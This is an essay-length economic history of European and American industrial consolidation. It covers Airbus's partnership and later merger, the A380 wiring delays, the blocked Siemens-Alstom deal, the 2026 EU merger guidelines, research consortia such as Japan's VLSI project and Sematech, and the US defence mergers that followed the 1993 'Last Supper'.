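In January 1970 the French government merged two state-owned aircraft makers and a missile company into Aérospatiale. France now had one large aerospace firm, but that firm built its next airliner, the A300, with firms in other countries through a partnership called Airbus. For thirty years the partners remained separate companies, each making part of the same aircraft. By the time they merged, in 2000 and 2001, Airbus was already winning about half of all new orders for large airliners.

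### A partnership of separate firms

In September 1967 the British, French and West German governments agreed to develop a 300-seat airliner for short and medium routes. Britain and France would each pay 37.5 per cent of the cost of the airframe, and West Germany 25 per cent. Sud Aviation, soon to be part of Aérospatiale, would lead the work, with Hawker Siddeley as the British partner and Rolls-Royce making the engines. BAC, the other large British group, opposed the project and argued for its own airliner, the Three-Eleven, according to the Science Museum Group.

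Britain withdrew in April 1969 because ministers doubted the aircraft would sell, and Rolls-Royce was by then busy with the RB211. Germany raised its share to match France's. Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and designed the wings, partly with its own money and partly with German help. Its successor, British Aerospace, joined as a full partner in 1979 with a 20 per cent share.

In December 1970 the partners set up Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets firms work together without merging. Airbus Industrie could sign contracts in its own name, but its profits and losses belonged to its members, who were also liable for its debts. It sold the aircraft and coordinated the work, while the partners owned the factories. Aérospatiale made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. The German partner made most of the fuselage, and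 Hawker Siddeley made the wings. CASA of Spain, which joined in 1971, made the horizontal tail.

The governments paid for much of the development through launch aid, loans that the partners repaid only as aircraft sold, so taxpayers carried much of the risk. For example, a government might lend a partner 300 million, to be repaid through a levy of 500,000 on each of the first 600 aircraft. If Airbus sold only 200, the government would get back 100 million and the partner would owe nothing more. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of this aid was a subsidy that had harmed Boeing, though it also ruled against subsidies to Boeing.

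### Why Airbus sold aircraft

The A300 entered service in 1974 as the only wide-bodied airliner with two engines. Its American rivals had three, which made them more expensive to run on short routes. The partners had chosen American engines that airlines already knew. They had also cut the aircraft to about 250 seats to appeal to more airlines, unlike de Havilland with the Trident.

Even so, Airbus sold almost no aircraft in 1976. A single company might have given up, but the governments kept paying. The breakthrough came in 1978, when the American carrier Eastern Air Lines ordered 23 after trying out four. Airbus eventually delivered 561 A300s, more than the VC10, the Trident and the One-Eleven combined.

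Airbus's history supports the Plowden committee's call for European partnerships more than its reasoning about small home markets, because Air France and Lufthansa bought only a few of the early aircraft. The partnership's main advantage was that several governments paid for one design and were willing to wait. A merged national firm would have had to get all that money from one government.

The arrangement was also wasteful. Each partner was both an owner of Airbus Industrie and a supplier to it, and only that partner knew what its parts cost to make. If British Aerospace charged £1 million more for a set of wings, it received all of it but, as a 20% owner, bore only £200,000 of the resulting loss to Airbus. The other partners had the same reason to overcharge. Airbus Industrie did not have to publish full accounts, so outsiders could not tell whether it made money.

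The partners also divided work by country and treated cost as secondary. Special transport aircraft carried wings and fuselage sections across Europe to Toulouse. When Germany wanted an assembly line as well, Airbus opened one in Hamburg for a longer version of its A320.

### The move to one company

In August 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of large airliners. That December the British, French and German leaders gave their aerospace companies until the end of March 1998 to produce a plan for a single European group. The companies accepted the aim but disagreed about ownership. British Aerospace and the German firm DASA, part of DaimlerChrysler, did not want to merge with a company that the French state controlled.

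The two firms came close to merging without Aérospatiale in 1998. Then GEC, the electrical group that the IRC had helped to build, put its defence business, Marconi Electronic Systems, up for sale. British Aerospace feared that a competitor would buy it, and agreed in January 1999 to pay £7.7 billion for it. The merged firm became BAE Systems, so the first large merger after the governments' call for a European company was a British one.

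DASA turned to France, which had brought private shareholders into Aérospatiale by merging it with the missile maker Matra. In July 2000 DASA, Aérospatiale-Matra and CASA formed the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). DaimlerChrysler held 30 per cent, and the French state and the Lagardère group, Matra's former owner, held another 30 per cent through a joint company. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each role. In 2001 Airbus became an ordinary company. EADS owned 80 per cent of it, and BAE Systems owned 20 per cent until selling its stake in 2006.

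Airbus had won more orders than Boeing in 1999, while it was still a partnership. The merger therefore can't explain how it caught up.

### The A380's wiring

The A380, a double-deck airliner with more than 500 seats, showed how little the new company had integrated its factories. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed much of it with an older version of the design program CATIA, while those in Toulouse used a newer one. The two versions did not exchange data reliably, so changes at one site did not always reach the shared computer model of the aircraft.

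Workers in Hamburg installed wiring in the A380's fuselage sections, which were then sent to Toulouse for assembly. Workers there found that some cables were too short to connect. They had to pull out wiring and refit it by hand, and because each airline had ordered a different cabin, a repair on one aircraft often did not suit the next. In June 2006 Airbus announced a further delay of six to seven months, and EADS shares fell by about a quarter in a day. By October the aircraft was about two years late. EADS expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010.

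Airbus could have required everyone to use the same software before design work began, but the old national companies had kept their own engineering departments and methods, and each was reluctant to change. In 2007 EADS moved to a single chief executive, and Airbus began to organise its factories by the part they made instead of by country.

A single national owner would not have guaranteed a better result. Boeing delivered its first 787 in 2011, more than three years late, after giving much of the design to outside suppliers. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, after 251 aircraft, because most airlines preferred smaller planes with two engines, not because of the wiring problems.

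### The governments step back

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems announced merger talks. EADS shareholders would have owned 60 per cent of the new company. The talks collapsed a month later, mainly because the British, French and German governments could not agree, and Germany in particular feared losing influence and jobs.

The failure led to a reform of EADS. That December the governments and the main industrial shareholders agreed to end the pact through which the French and German sides jointly controlled the company. France and Germany would each hold no more than 12 per cent, and Spain about 4. Germany bought shares through its development bank, KfW, to match France's holding. The governments lost their veto over ordinary business decisions but kept protections for sensitive military work. Shareholders approved the changes in March 2013, and EADS later took the name Airbus.

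### Siemens and Alstom

Supporters of European champions often cite Airbus as a model. In September 2017 Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France proposed to follow it by merging their train businesses. The new group would have had its headquarters in France and annual sales of €15.3 billion, with Siemens owning half the shares, according to DW's *EU blocks Siemens-Alstom merger*. Supporters of the merger wanted a rival to CRRC, China's state-controlled train maker. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes that the French and German governments strongly favoured the deal. But the European Commission, which enforces EU merger rules, blocked it in February 2019.

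Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, explained the Commission's decision in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens* (2019). The Commission objected to the loss of competition in signalling and in trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour or more. In some signalling markets, no competitor would have remained. The Commission had no objection in metros and many other types of train, where the two companies had strong competitors. The companies offered to sell or license a mixture of assets, but customers and rivals told the Commission that this would not create a workable competitor.

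The Commission also examined the threat from China. CRRC did more than 90 per cent of its business at home. No Chinese firm had bid for a signalling contract in Europe or delivered a very high-speed train outside China, and Vestager saw no prospect of one entering the European market in the foreseeable future. CRRC has since supplied the trains for a high-speed line in Indonesia that opened in 2023, but Indonesia relied on Chinese loans for the line, so the sale is weak evidence that CRRC could win an order from a European railway.

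Alstom instead bought the train business of Bombardier, a Canadian company, in 2021. The Commission had approved the purchase on condition that Alstom sell some factories and products.

Airbus is a poor precedent for the Siemens-Alstom merger. The Commission cleared the creation of EADS in 2000, and Airbus has no European rival in large airliners, but any European airline can buy from Boeing. A railway that disliked the merged company's signalling would in some cases have had no other supplier.

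### New merger guidelines

Within two weeks of the decision, the French and German economy ministers suggested that national governments might be allowed to overrule the Commission in some merger cases. The EU has not adopted that idea. Instead, in April 2026 the Commission published new draft guidelines for judging mergers, the biggest revision in two decades.

The draft EU merger guidelines are favorable to mergers that help European industry compete. They devote 15 pages to the possible benefits of a merger, up from two in the old guidelines, and for the first time count benefits to society at large, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control*. Mondaq's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Control Guidelines* (2026) adds that the draft treats greater scale as positive where the merging firms do not overlap significantly. The legal test is still whether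 a merger would significantly impede effective competition, and the draft gives politicians no power to override a decision.

That condition excludes many champions, because the savings governments hope for usually come from combining overlapping businesses, as in GEC's merger with English Electric. Siemens and Alstom would probably still have to sell one of their competing signalling businesses, though they could now argue more fully that the merger would increase investment.

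Officials will have more discretion. Bernd Meyring, a competition lawyer, says courts review how officials weigh benefits against harm only to a very limited extent, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟将通过二十余年最大并购指南修订 为抗衡中美的“欧洲冠军”开绿灯* (2026). Marta Sendrowicz, another lawyer it quotes, thinks the risk of court challenges is considerable. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, expects companies to overwhelm officials with consultants' reports about competitiveness and resilience.

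Some critics think the Commission was already approving too many mergers. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the European consumers' organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised firms' margins over cost.

On 1 December, ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas* (2026) reported that Teresa Ribera, the current competition commissioner, had told the European Parliament that the final text would probably appear within days. Three days later, Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported that the EU was due to adopt it early the following week.

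### The space merger

The first big test of the new approach will probably be Project Bromo, a plan by Airbus, Thales of France and Leonardo of Italy to combine their satellite businesses. They signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 October 2025. According to Airbus (2025), it would own 35 per cent of the new company and the other two 32.5 per cent each, under joint control. The company, which would not make rockets, would have about 25,000 employees and annual sales of about €6.5 billion.

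Thales and Leonardo already jointly own the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, so in satellite manufacturing the plan mainly merges two large competitors. Airbus lost €900 million in its space business in 2024 and announced up to 2,500 job cuts, while Thales Alenia Space cut 15 per cent of its staff, according to Money.bg's *SpaceX превзема небето над главите ни*. Guillaume Faury, who runs Airbus, says Europe has the skills and technology to compete with SpaceX but lacks scale, according to ECO's *Airbus e Leonardo pedem luz verde de Bruxelas para criar rival europeu* (2026). SpaceX also launches its own satellites, an advantage the merged company would lack because the merger does not include rockets.

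The companies expect the merger to raise annual operating income by a "mid triple digit million" euro amount five years after completion. If that means €500 million, all of it from lower costs, the saving is nearly 8 per cent of sales. By Williamson's simple rule, if prices start at cost and the elasticity of demand is 2, that saving would outweigh the harm from a price rise of more than 25 per cent. But the Commission also asks whether customers would benefit, and many customers are governments that want to buy military satellites from a European supplier.

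The German satellite maker OHB and Spain's Indra Space oppose the plan. OHB works with Thales Alenia Space on some programmes and fears the merger would disrupt its supplies. Its chief executive said in May 2026 that the company was considering legal action if the EU approved the merger, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Konkurrenz für Musks SpaceX*. Boursorama's *Guerre des étoiles* reports that OHB has already gone to court, and that Airbus has offered to sell some assets to win approval.

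Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, publicly backed Bromo in September 2026, before the companies had formally notified it. A liberal member of the European Parliament called this an abuse of power, according to Magyar Nemzet's *„Ez hatalommal való visszaélés!* (2026). Ribera replied that political support did not suspend the rules. Berliner Zeitung reported in October that the Commission was nevertheless considering a quick clearance, which might require the companies to sell some activities. On 17 November Leonardo's chief executive, Lorenzo Mariani, said the companies were finalising an offer but did not want concessions that would weaken the champion they were trying to build, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Leonardo*.

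By early December the companies had not yet signed a binding framework agreement. Boursorama's *Paris pose ses conditions à la coentreprise satellitaire Bromo* reported that the signing and formal notification were expected that month, and that the transfer of the businesses was planned for the summer of 2027. The French government had set conditions requiring the new company to keep its activities in Europe, preserve jobs and protect critical technologies. Nearly 10,000 of the employees work in France. If Italy, Germany and Spain ask for similar promises, the company will find it hard to close duplicate sites and may lose much of the expected saving.

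## Research consortia as an alternative to merger, 1962 to 2026

Unlike the Airbus partners, who shared a single product, members of a research consortium share only research and then compete with each other using the results. Japanese computer makers tried this in the 1960s, and chipmakers in Japan, the United States and Europe did so later, usually with public money.

Members typically pay part of the cost and lend engineers, who bring what they learn back to their employers. The rules on who owns the results vary. Before 1990 the Japanese government had many consortia hold their own patents, while Sematech, an American chipmaking consortium, at first licensed its results only to members for two years. Every consortium also has to decide how close to finished products its joint work should get. Members have a reason to hide their best ideas from each other if the consortium works on finished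 products, but they may have little use for the results if the work is too far removed from products.

### Japan's early computer consortia

Fujitsu, NEC and Oki formed a consortium in July 1962 to build a large computer, FONTAC, with a subsidy from MITI. They finished it in November 1964. Fujitsu had been in charge of the central processor, and it later improved the main computer and sold it as the FACOM 230-50, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The companies did not have to agree on a product that all of them would sell.

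In December 1966 MITI launched its next, more ambitious project, which aimed to outperform IBM's System/360 within five years. MITI hoped Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu would adopt a common design, so that one operating system would run on all their computers. The three had set up a jointly owned company, Japan Software, that October to write the operating system. MITI put 10 billion yen (about $28 million) into the project, of which 8.5 billion went to Hitachi, NEC and Japan Software, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023).

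The companies never agreed on a design. A common operating system would have let customers move their programs from one maker's computers to another's, so each company risked losing customers. Unlike the state telephone company, which had a similar project, MITI also did not plan to buy the computers. The ministry paid Japan Software for the common parts of the operating system and the three makers for the parts specific to their machines. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Software*, nobody used the common parts. Japan Software ran into financial trouble when the government contract ended, and closed in December 1972.

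The project may still have helped the companies learn to make chips. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Establishment of the Ultra-High-Performance Electronic Computer Research Association* also credits it with new computers from Hitachi in 1967 and from Fujitsu and NEC in 1968. But Hitachi's came out too soon after the project began for the project to have contributed much.

### The VLSI project

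In 1976 MITI started a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant putting far more transistors on each chip. MITI wanted Japanese computer makers to be ready for IBM's next range. The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Toshiba and two joint ventures between them. The project cost about 73 billion yen (roughly $300 million), of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, MITI's successor.

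About 100 researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked full time in a joint laboratory, on premises rented from NEC. The laboratory had its own entrance and dining room, so that NEC would gain no advantage from being next door. Yasuo Tarui, the government scientist who ran it, limited its work to "fundamental and common problems", mainly silicon crystals and ways of making finer circuits, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The joint laboratory did not work on chip design, which was closer to the products the companies sold. The companies did that kind of work in two other laboratories, one shared by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba, which had been partners in computers since 1971.

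The project had its clearest effect on chipmaking equipment. Japanese chipmakers had depended on American machines, and *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports an estimate that the project itself spent between a quarter and a third of its money on them. But the project also paid Nikon and Canon to supply equipment, although they were not members and did not receive the research results. In 1980 Nikon introduced a wafer stepper, a machine that projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer one section at a time, and Canon followed in 1983. An American company, GCA, had held about 90 per cent of the market until then, but Nikon and Canon went on to dominate it.

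This was partly luck. The project's planners had expected chipmakers to need electron beams to draw finer circuits, but light, which steppers use, kept working for much longer than they thought it would.

METI notes that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988. Not all of that rise was due to the project. Japanese makers also controlled quality well, and they were large electrical companies that could pay for new chip factories out of their other businesses. Some company insiders, however, said that only the equipment makers benefited from the project. They complained that it concentrated on memory chips and neglected microprocessors, partly because it excluded consumer electronics firms such as Sharp and Matsushita.

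### Sematech

Japan's success alarmed American chipmakers. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said the Americans were excellent at device technology but "weren't doing a good job" in manufacturing, according to the National Academies. In August 1987 fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech to improve manufacturing. The Defense Department, which worried about depending on foreign chips, contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. A 1984 law had already relaxed antitrust rules for joint research.

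Each member of Sematech paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a per cent. Small firms complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Members supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for periods of six to 30 months. Sematech could not sell chips, and members could do as much of their own research as they liked.

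At first Sematech bought equipment and tested it on its own production lines, but it soon turned to helping American suppliers make better equipment. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of a budget of $233 million, in 1991, according to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. Helping suppliers suited companies that competed in chips, because they all bought the same kinds of machines and most did not sell them.

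But three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving grants to suppliers instead. Their rivals outside the consortium could benefit from those grants without paying dues. Sematech had barred suppliers from selling the new equipment to non-members for a year, but dropped this rule in late 1991 after suppliers and non-members objected. Members could still get the equipment six to nine months early.

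Federal funding for Sematech ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. Flamm and Wang (2003) point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the remaining members then paid more than before. This is good evidence that the companies found Sematech useful, though it does not show that taxpayers got their money's worth.

Sematech turned away a Japanese chipmaker's American subsidiary in 1988, but it began working with foreign companies in 1995 and later admitted them as members. In a later consortium, Intel, Motorola and AMD worked with three federal laboratories on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing finer circuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*. The Dutch company ASML took part in that work and is now the only company that sells EUV machines. American chipmakers got the equipment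 they needed, but a government that wants a national champion may not like that the only supplier is foreign.

### Less duplication or less effort

Irwin and Klenow tested whether Sematech changed how much its members spent on research. They used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's members, and compared research spending as a share of sales. They allowed for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and changes that affected the whole industry.

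Sematech members' research spending rose after 1988 from an average of 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that Sematech had lowered its members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales, or about $300 million a year. That figure counts members' dues as research spending.

They thought the likeliest explanation was that members had stopped duplicating each other's work. Their model shows how this could happen:

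*effective research = own research + θ × (members' dues + federal money)*

Here θ is the value to a company of a dollar spent by Sematech, compared with a dollar the company spends itself. Suppose fourteen equal companies each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches them. Sematech's budget is then 28 per cent of one company's sales. If θ is 0.1, the joint research is worth 2.8 per cent of sales to each company. Each company can cut its own research by that amount and still know as much as before. Since it pays 1 per cent in dues, its total research spending falls by 1.8 per cent of sales, the top of the estimated range.

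The other possibility is that members simply did less research. Ruling this out would require showing that their technology advanced as fast as it would have without Sematech. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year for them to draw a conclusion. Members' profits did rise relative to non-members', which fits their explanation, but a company that neglects research can also look more profitable for a few years.

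Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the data. They could not reproduce many of the published figures, even with data and code from Irwin and Klenow. Only 11 of the 71 companies were broad chipmakers like Sematech's members, and 12 were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates remained very imprecise. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

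They also showed that sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies must each do $60 million of preliminary research before spending $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million. Neither would start alone, because the total cost is $110 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million in total and both go ahead. A rise or fall in research spending is therefore not enough to judge whether a consortium worked.

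Irwin and Klenow argued that if Sematech only removed duplication, it did not need a subsidy, because the companies would gain enough to fund the consortium themselves. Flamm and Wang replied that firms can underinvest even then, since customers often receive part of the benefit of an invention. The members' decision to keep paying after 1996 supports Irwin and Klenow's view that the subsidy did not need to continue, but it is weaker evidence about whether Sematech would have started without one.

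### Patents from Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara made a larger comparison in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, which covers about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents before, during and after each project in the technologies it worked on, and compared the counts with those of similar companies outside it.

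Members gained on outsiders, but in the strictest comparison the gain was only about 5 per cent. The gain levelled off as projects were ending and then grew. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that, because the consortium owned patents from the joint work, companies waited to patent useful discoveries until they could own the patents themselves. The 5 per cent may include the effect of extra spending, since companies often ran their own research in parallel when a technology looked promising.

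Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research. In a survey, research managers rated how basic or applied each project was on a five-point scale. A one-point move towards basic research went with an increase in patents roughly 70 to 80 per cent larger. That figure is too large to take at face value, because it rests on managers' impressions of about fifty projects that may have differed in other ways, but the direction of the result is more believable.

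Members also gained more when they worked on similar technologies, presumably because they could learn more from one another. Weaker evidence suggested that consortia did worse when their members sold similar products, but in the strictest test this effect could not be distinguished from chance. In theory, it could arise because research that lowers every member's costs leads them to cut prices, so customers receive much of the benefit and members have less reason to contribute. A merger would solve that problem for the companies, but customers would lose the lower prices. The VLSI project, which predates the study period, shows, however, that close rivals can cooperate if their joint research does not extend to products.

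### JESSI and the Fifth Generation

Europe answered the VLSI project with the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), which ran from 1989 to 1996. Its members included Philips, Siemens and Thomson, and its budget, half of it public, was cut from about $3.5 billion to $2.4 billion. It nearly collapsed in 1991. The European Commission reduced its contribution, Philips withdrew from most of the work because it was short of money, and JESSI expelled ICL from key projects after Fujitsu took it over. Europe's share of the chip market fell in the early 1990s. Sigurdson concludes that JESSI achieved little for its size but did not fail outright. But one of its results was a precise wafer stepper, and ASML later overtook Nikon and Canon in the stepper market, so Europe's share of the chip market in the early 1990s may be too harsh a test.

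Japan's Fifth Generation project was a more complete commercial failure. From 1982 to 1992 MITI paid for a central institute where researchers from rival companies developed computers designed to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. They built working machines, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones. Like the VLSI project, it did basic research in a joint laboratory, but it committed its members to one idea of what future computers would be. Such a project could be rated a success in a study that counts patents, even though its products did not sell.

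### When consortia have worked

The VLSI project and Sematech worked on manufacturing problems that members faced whatever chips they sold. Japan Software tried to create something that would have made its owners' products interchangeable, and the owners had no promise of orders to make up for that. A consortium therefore suits a government that wants better technology from several companies, but it is a poor way to make them agree on one product.

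Minimum dues helped Sematech by preventing members from paying almost nothing and relying on everyone else's contributions. Members could leave with two years' notice, which gave its managers a reason to keep the research useful. Members also helped by lending engineers to Sematech. Their executives said that technology spread most easily when people met face to face.

There is less agreement about funding. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *DARPA Consortia analysis and recommendations* (2017) advised the American government to spend $200 million to $300 million a year for ten years to match earlier successes, and to follow industry's lead. But JESSI achieved little for its size, even though its reduced budget came to about $300 million a year over eight years. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that a consortium's design seemed to matter more than its budget, although they could not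 measure spending accurately.

A consortium's members also need enough money to use what they learn. The VLSI project's members could afford new factories, so they could turn joint research into cheap memory chips. A consortium would not have done the same for Machines Bull in 1964 or for ICL's predecessors, because they could not pay for their next computers without outside help.

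## American defence and rocket makers, 1993 to 2026

In 1993, while it was still helping to fund Sematech, the Defense Department encouraged its weapons suppliers to merge. It warned them to expect fewer contracts, helped pay for reorganisation and often supported their mergers before the competition authorities but, unlike the IRC in Britain, it did not choose which firms should combine. In 2006 it also backed a joint venture between the only two companies that could launch its large satellites. The venture had no competitor for those launches until SpaceX qualified in 2015.

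### The Last Supper

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the evening the Last Supper. He recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked Aspin why they were there, Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Perry then urged the companies to combine, saying that budget cuts after the Cold War would endanger at least half of the makers of combat jets, missiles and satellites at the dinner.

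The forecast put pressure on companies to merge because no other customer could replace the Pentagon, whose budget had been falling since the mid-1980s. Unlike British ministers, who had promised aircraft orders to firms that merged, Perry made no promises and left the companies to find their own partners.

The Department also made merging cheaper by deciding in 1993 that merged companies could charge restructuring costs, such as the cost of closing a factory, to their existing contracts. On many defence contracts the government pays the company's actual costs, so it also receives most of the savings from a closure. A company that had to pay for the closure itself would have little reason to go ahead. If a closure cost $100 million and saved $40 million a year, the government would recover its money in two and a half years.

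Critics in Congress called these reimbursements "payoffs for layoffs". In 1994 Congress required the Department to certify that each restructuring would reduce its overall costs, and in 1997 it generally required savings of at least twice the payments. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that merged companies had cut their operating costs. But it could not isolate the effect of restructuring, because changes in the amount of work also affected costs. Such an audit also could not show whether the companies would have closed the same factories without the payments.

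Merger law was the remaining obstacle. In 1992 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that review mergers, sued to stop Olin and Alliant from combining their tank ammunition businesses. An Army official was willing to say only that the Army did not object to the deal, and the judge blocked it. In *Competition Policy Retrospective*, the legal scholar and former FTC commissioner William Kovacic writes that he suspects clear support from the Department would have changed the result. The Department later set up an office to give the agencies a single opinion on each merger. That opinion usually decided the matter, because neither agency wanted to argue in court that a merger would harm the military when the military disagreed.

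Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says the number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five. This well-known figure comes from a 2002 government commission and makes the industry look more concentrated than it was. The five largest contractors received 21.7 per cent of defence contract spending in 1990 and 31.3 per cent in 2000, so other firms still received more than two thirds. Consolidation was much greater in some types of weapons. The number of companies making tactical missiles, for example, fell from 13 in 1990 to three in 1998.

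The mergers had begun before the dinner. Lockheed agreed to buy General Dynamics' fighter business in December 1992. A study that the Department cites found that mergers in the industry averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when budgets were falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the growth after 2001. Some of the companies would therefore have merged anyway, though probably fewer would have done so, and more slowly, if the Department had opposed them.

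### Lockheed and Northrop

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman for $11.6 billion. Both companies had grown through mergers that the government had allowed, but this time the Justice Department sued to block the deal. According to the Justice Department (1998), it was the largest merger federal officials had ever challenged. The military would have lost competition in areas including aircraft radar and sonar for ships and submarines.

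William Cohen, by then the Secretary of Defense, opposed the merger too. He wrote that it presented "an unprecedented combination of horizontal and vertical problems", according to the Justice Department's complaint. The horizontal problem was that the two companies competed with each other. The vertical problem was that Northrop made electronics that Lockheed's rivals needed for their aircraft and ships, and after the merger Lockheed could have refused to supply those rivals or charged them more.

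Officials demanded that Lockheed sell nearly all of Northrop's defence electronics, the main reason Lockheed wanted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The companies abandoned the merger in July 1998. The Department had kept a way to stop the mergers it had encouraged, but used it only after most of the large ones were complete.

The Department did not always oppose monopolies after that. In 2013 the FTC found that merging two rocket engine makers, Aerojet and Rocketdyne, would create a monopoly in certain control systems, but it allowed the deal because the Department supported it. When Lockheed tried to buy the combined company, the FTC sued, and Lockheed dropped the deal in February 2022 (Heritage Foundation, 2022). The 2013 merger had made Lockheed's bid more dangerous because it left rival missile makers with fewer places to buy engines.

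### What the mergers did to contracts

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) provides the best evidence on the mergers of the 1990s. It uses records of 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 markets such as guided missiles and ground vehicles. The same merger affected these markets very differently. Lockheed and Martin Marietta both made guided missiles, so their merger removed a competitor from that market. In the market for guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had about 21 per cent of sales and Lockheed almost none, so the merger had very little effect on competition.

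Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. If nothing else changes, a merger raises the index by

*(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab*

where *a* and *b* are the two firms' shares. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.62 per cent and Martin Marietta 4.86 per cent, so the expected increase was 2 × 0.2162 × 0.0486, or about 0.02. In guns it was about 0.0001. Carril and Duggan used these expected increases to estimate what concentration did to contracts. They did not rely on actual concentration alone, because a market can become concentrated for other reasons, such as one firm inventing a better product.

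A merger of two firms, each with 10 per cent of the market, also raises the index by 0.02. Carril and Duggan estimate that a rise of this size increases the share of money the Department awards without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. They estimate that it also raises the share spent through cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15 per cent. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's costs and adds a fee, so the company has less reason to keep costs down.

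The government blocked a merger between Lockheed and Northrop, so the paper used the markets where the two companies overlapped as a check. If companies were simply planning mergers in markets that were already becoming less competitive, these markets should have shown the same changes, but they did not.

But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the military paid. Total spending fell in the markets most affected by the mergers, although this is weak evidence because the records do not show how many items the Department bought. So they also examined 194 major weapons programmes, 118 of them run by companies that took part in the mergers. After a merger, the estimated total cost of those companies' programmes rose by only 1 to 2 per cent compared with the others, which could easily be chance. They think the government's power as the main buyer stopped the merged companies from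 charging more.

The study did not find that the mergers raised costs, but given its margin of error, the true effect on a programme could be anything from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent. Carril and Duggan also warn that a merger may change the prices of rivals, which would make them a poor comparison. Most of the programmes had begun before the mergers, when more companies were competing for them. The study ends in 2001, too early to show what happened when the Department next needed a new fighter or missile. Its results count against the claim that the mergers quickly made weapons much more expensive, but give little support to the claim that they produced large savings for taxpayers.

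### The Department changes its mind

By 2022 the Department regarded having so few suppliers as a threat to national security. In the report that counted five prime contractors, it acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between mergers and the prices of weapons programmes, but it was more worried about innovation and supply. Three companies made 90 per cent of its missiles, and the number of shipbuilders making surface warships had fallen from eight in 1990 to two. The Department promised to scrutinise mergers more closely and give new suppliers more help.

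The war in Ukraine made the supply problem urgent. In January 2023 Halimah Najieb-Locke, a Pentagon official responsible for the defence industry, said that relying on fewer contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production" (Thropp, 2023). The mergers only partly explain this. For decades the Department had ordered munitions in small and uneven quantities, and a company paid for 500 missiles a year will not keep a factory that can make 2,000. Thirteen missile makers with the same orders might also have closed their spare production lines, but the Department would have had more companies to turn to when it wanted to expand production.

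*The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) observes that people who want to reform military purchasing often trace its problems to the 1993 dinner. Perry himself came to regret the result, saying the Department would have been better off with more small firms than with a few large ones.

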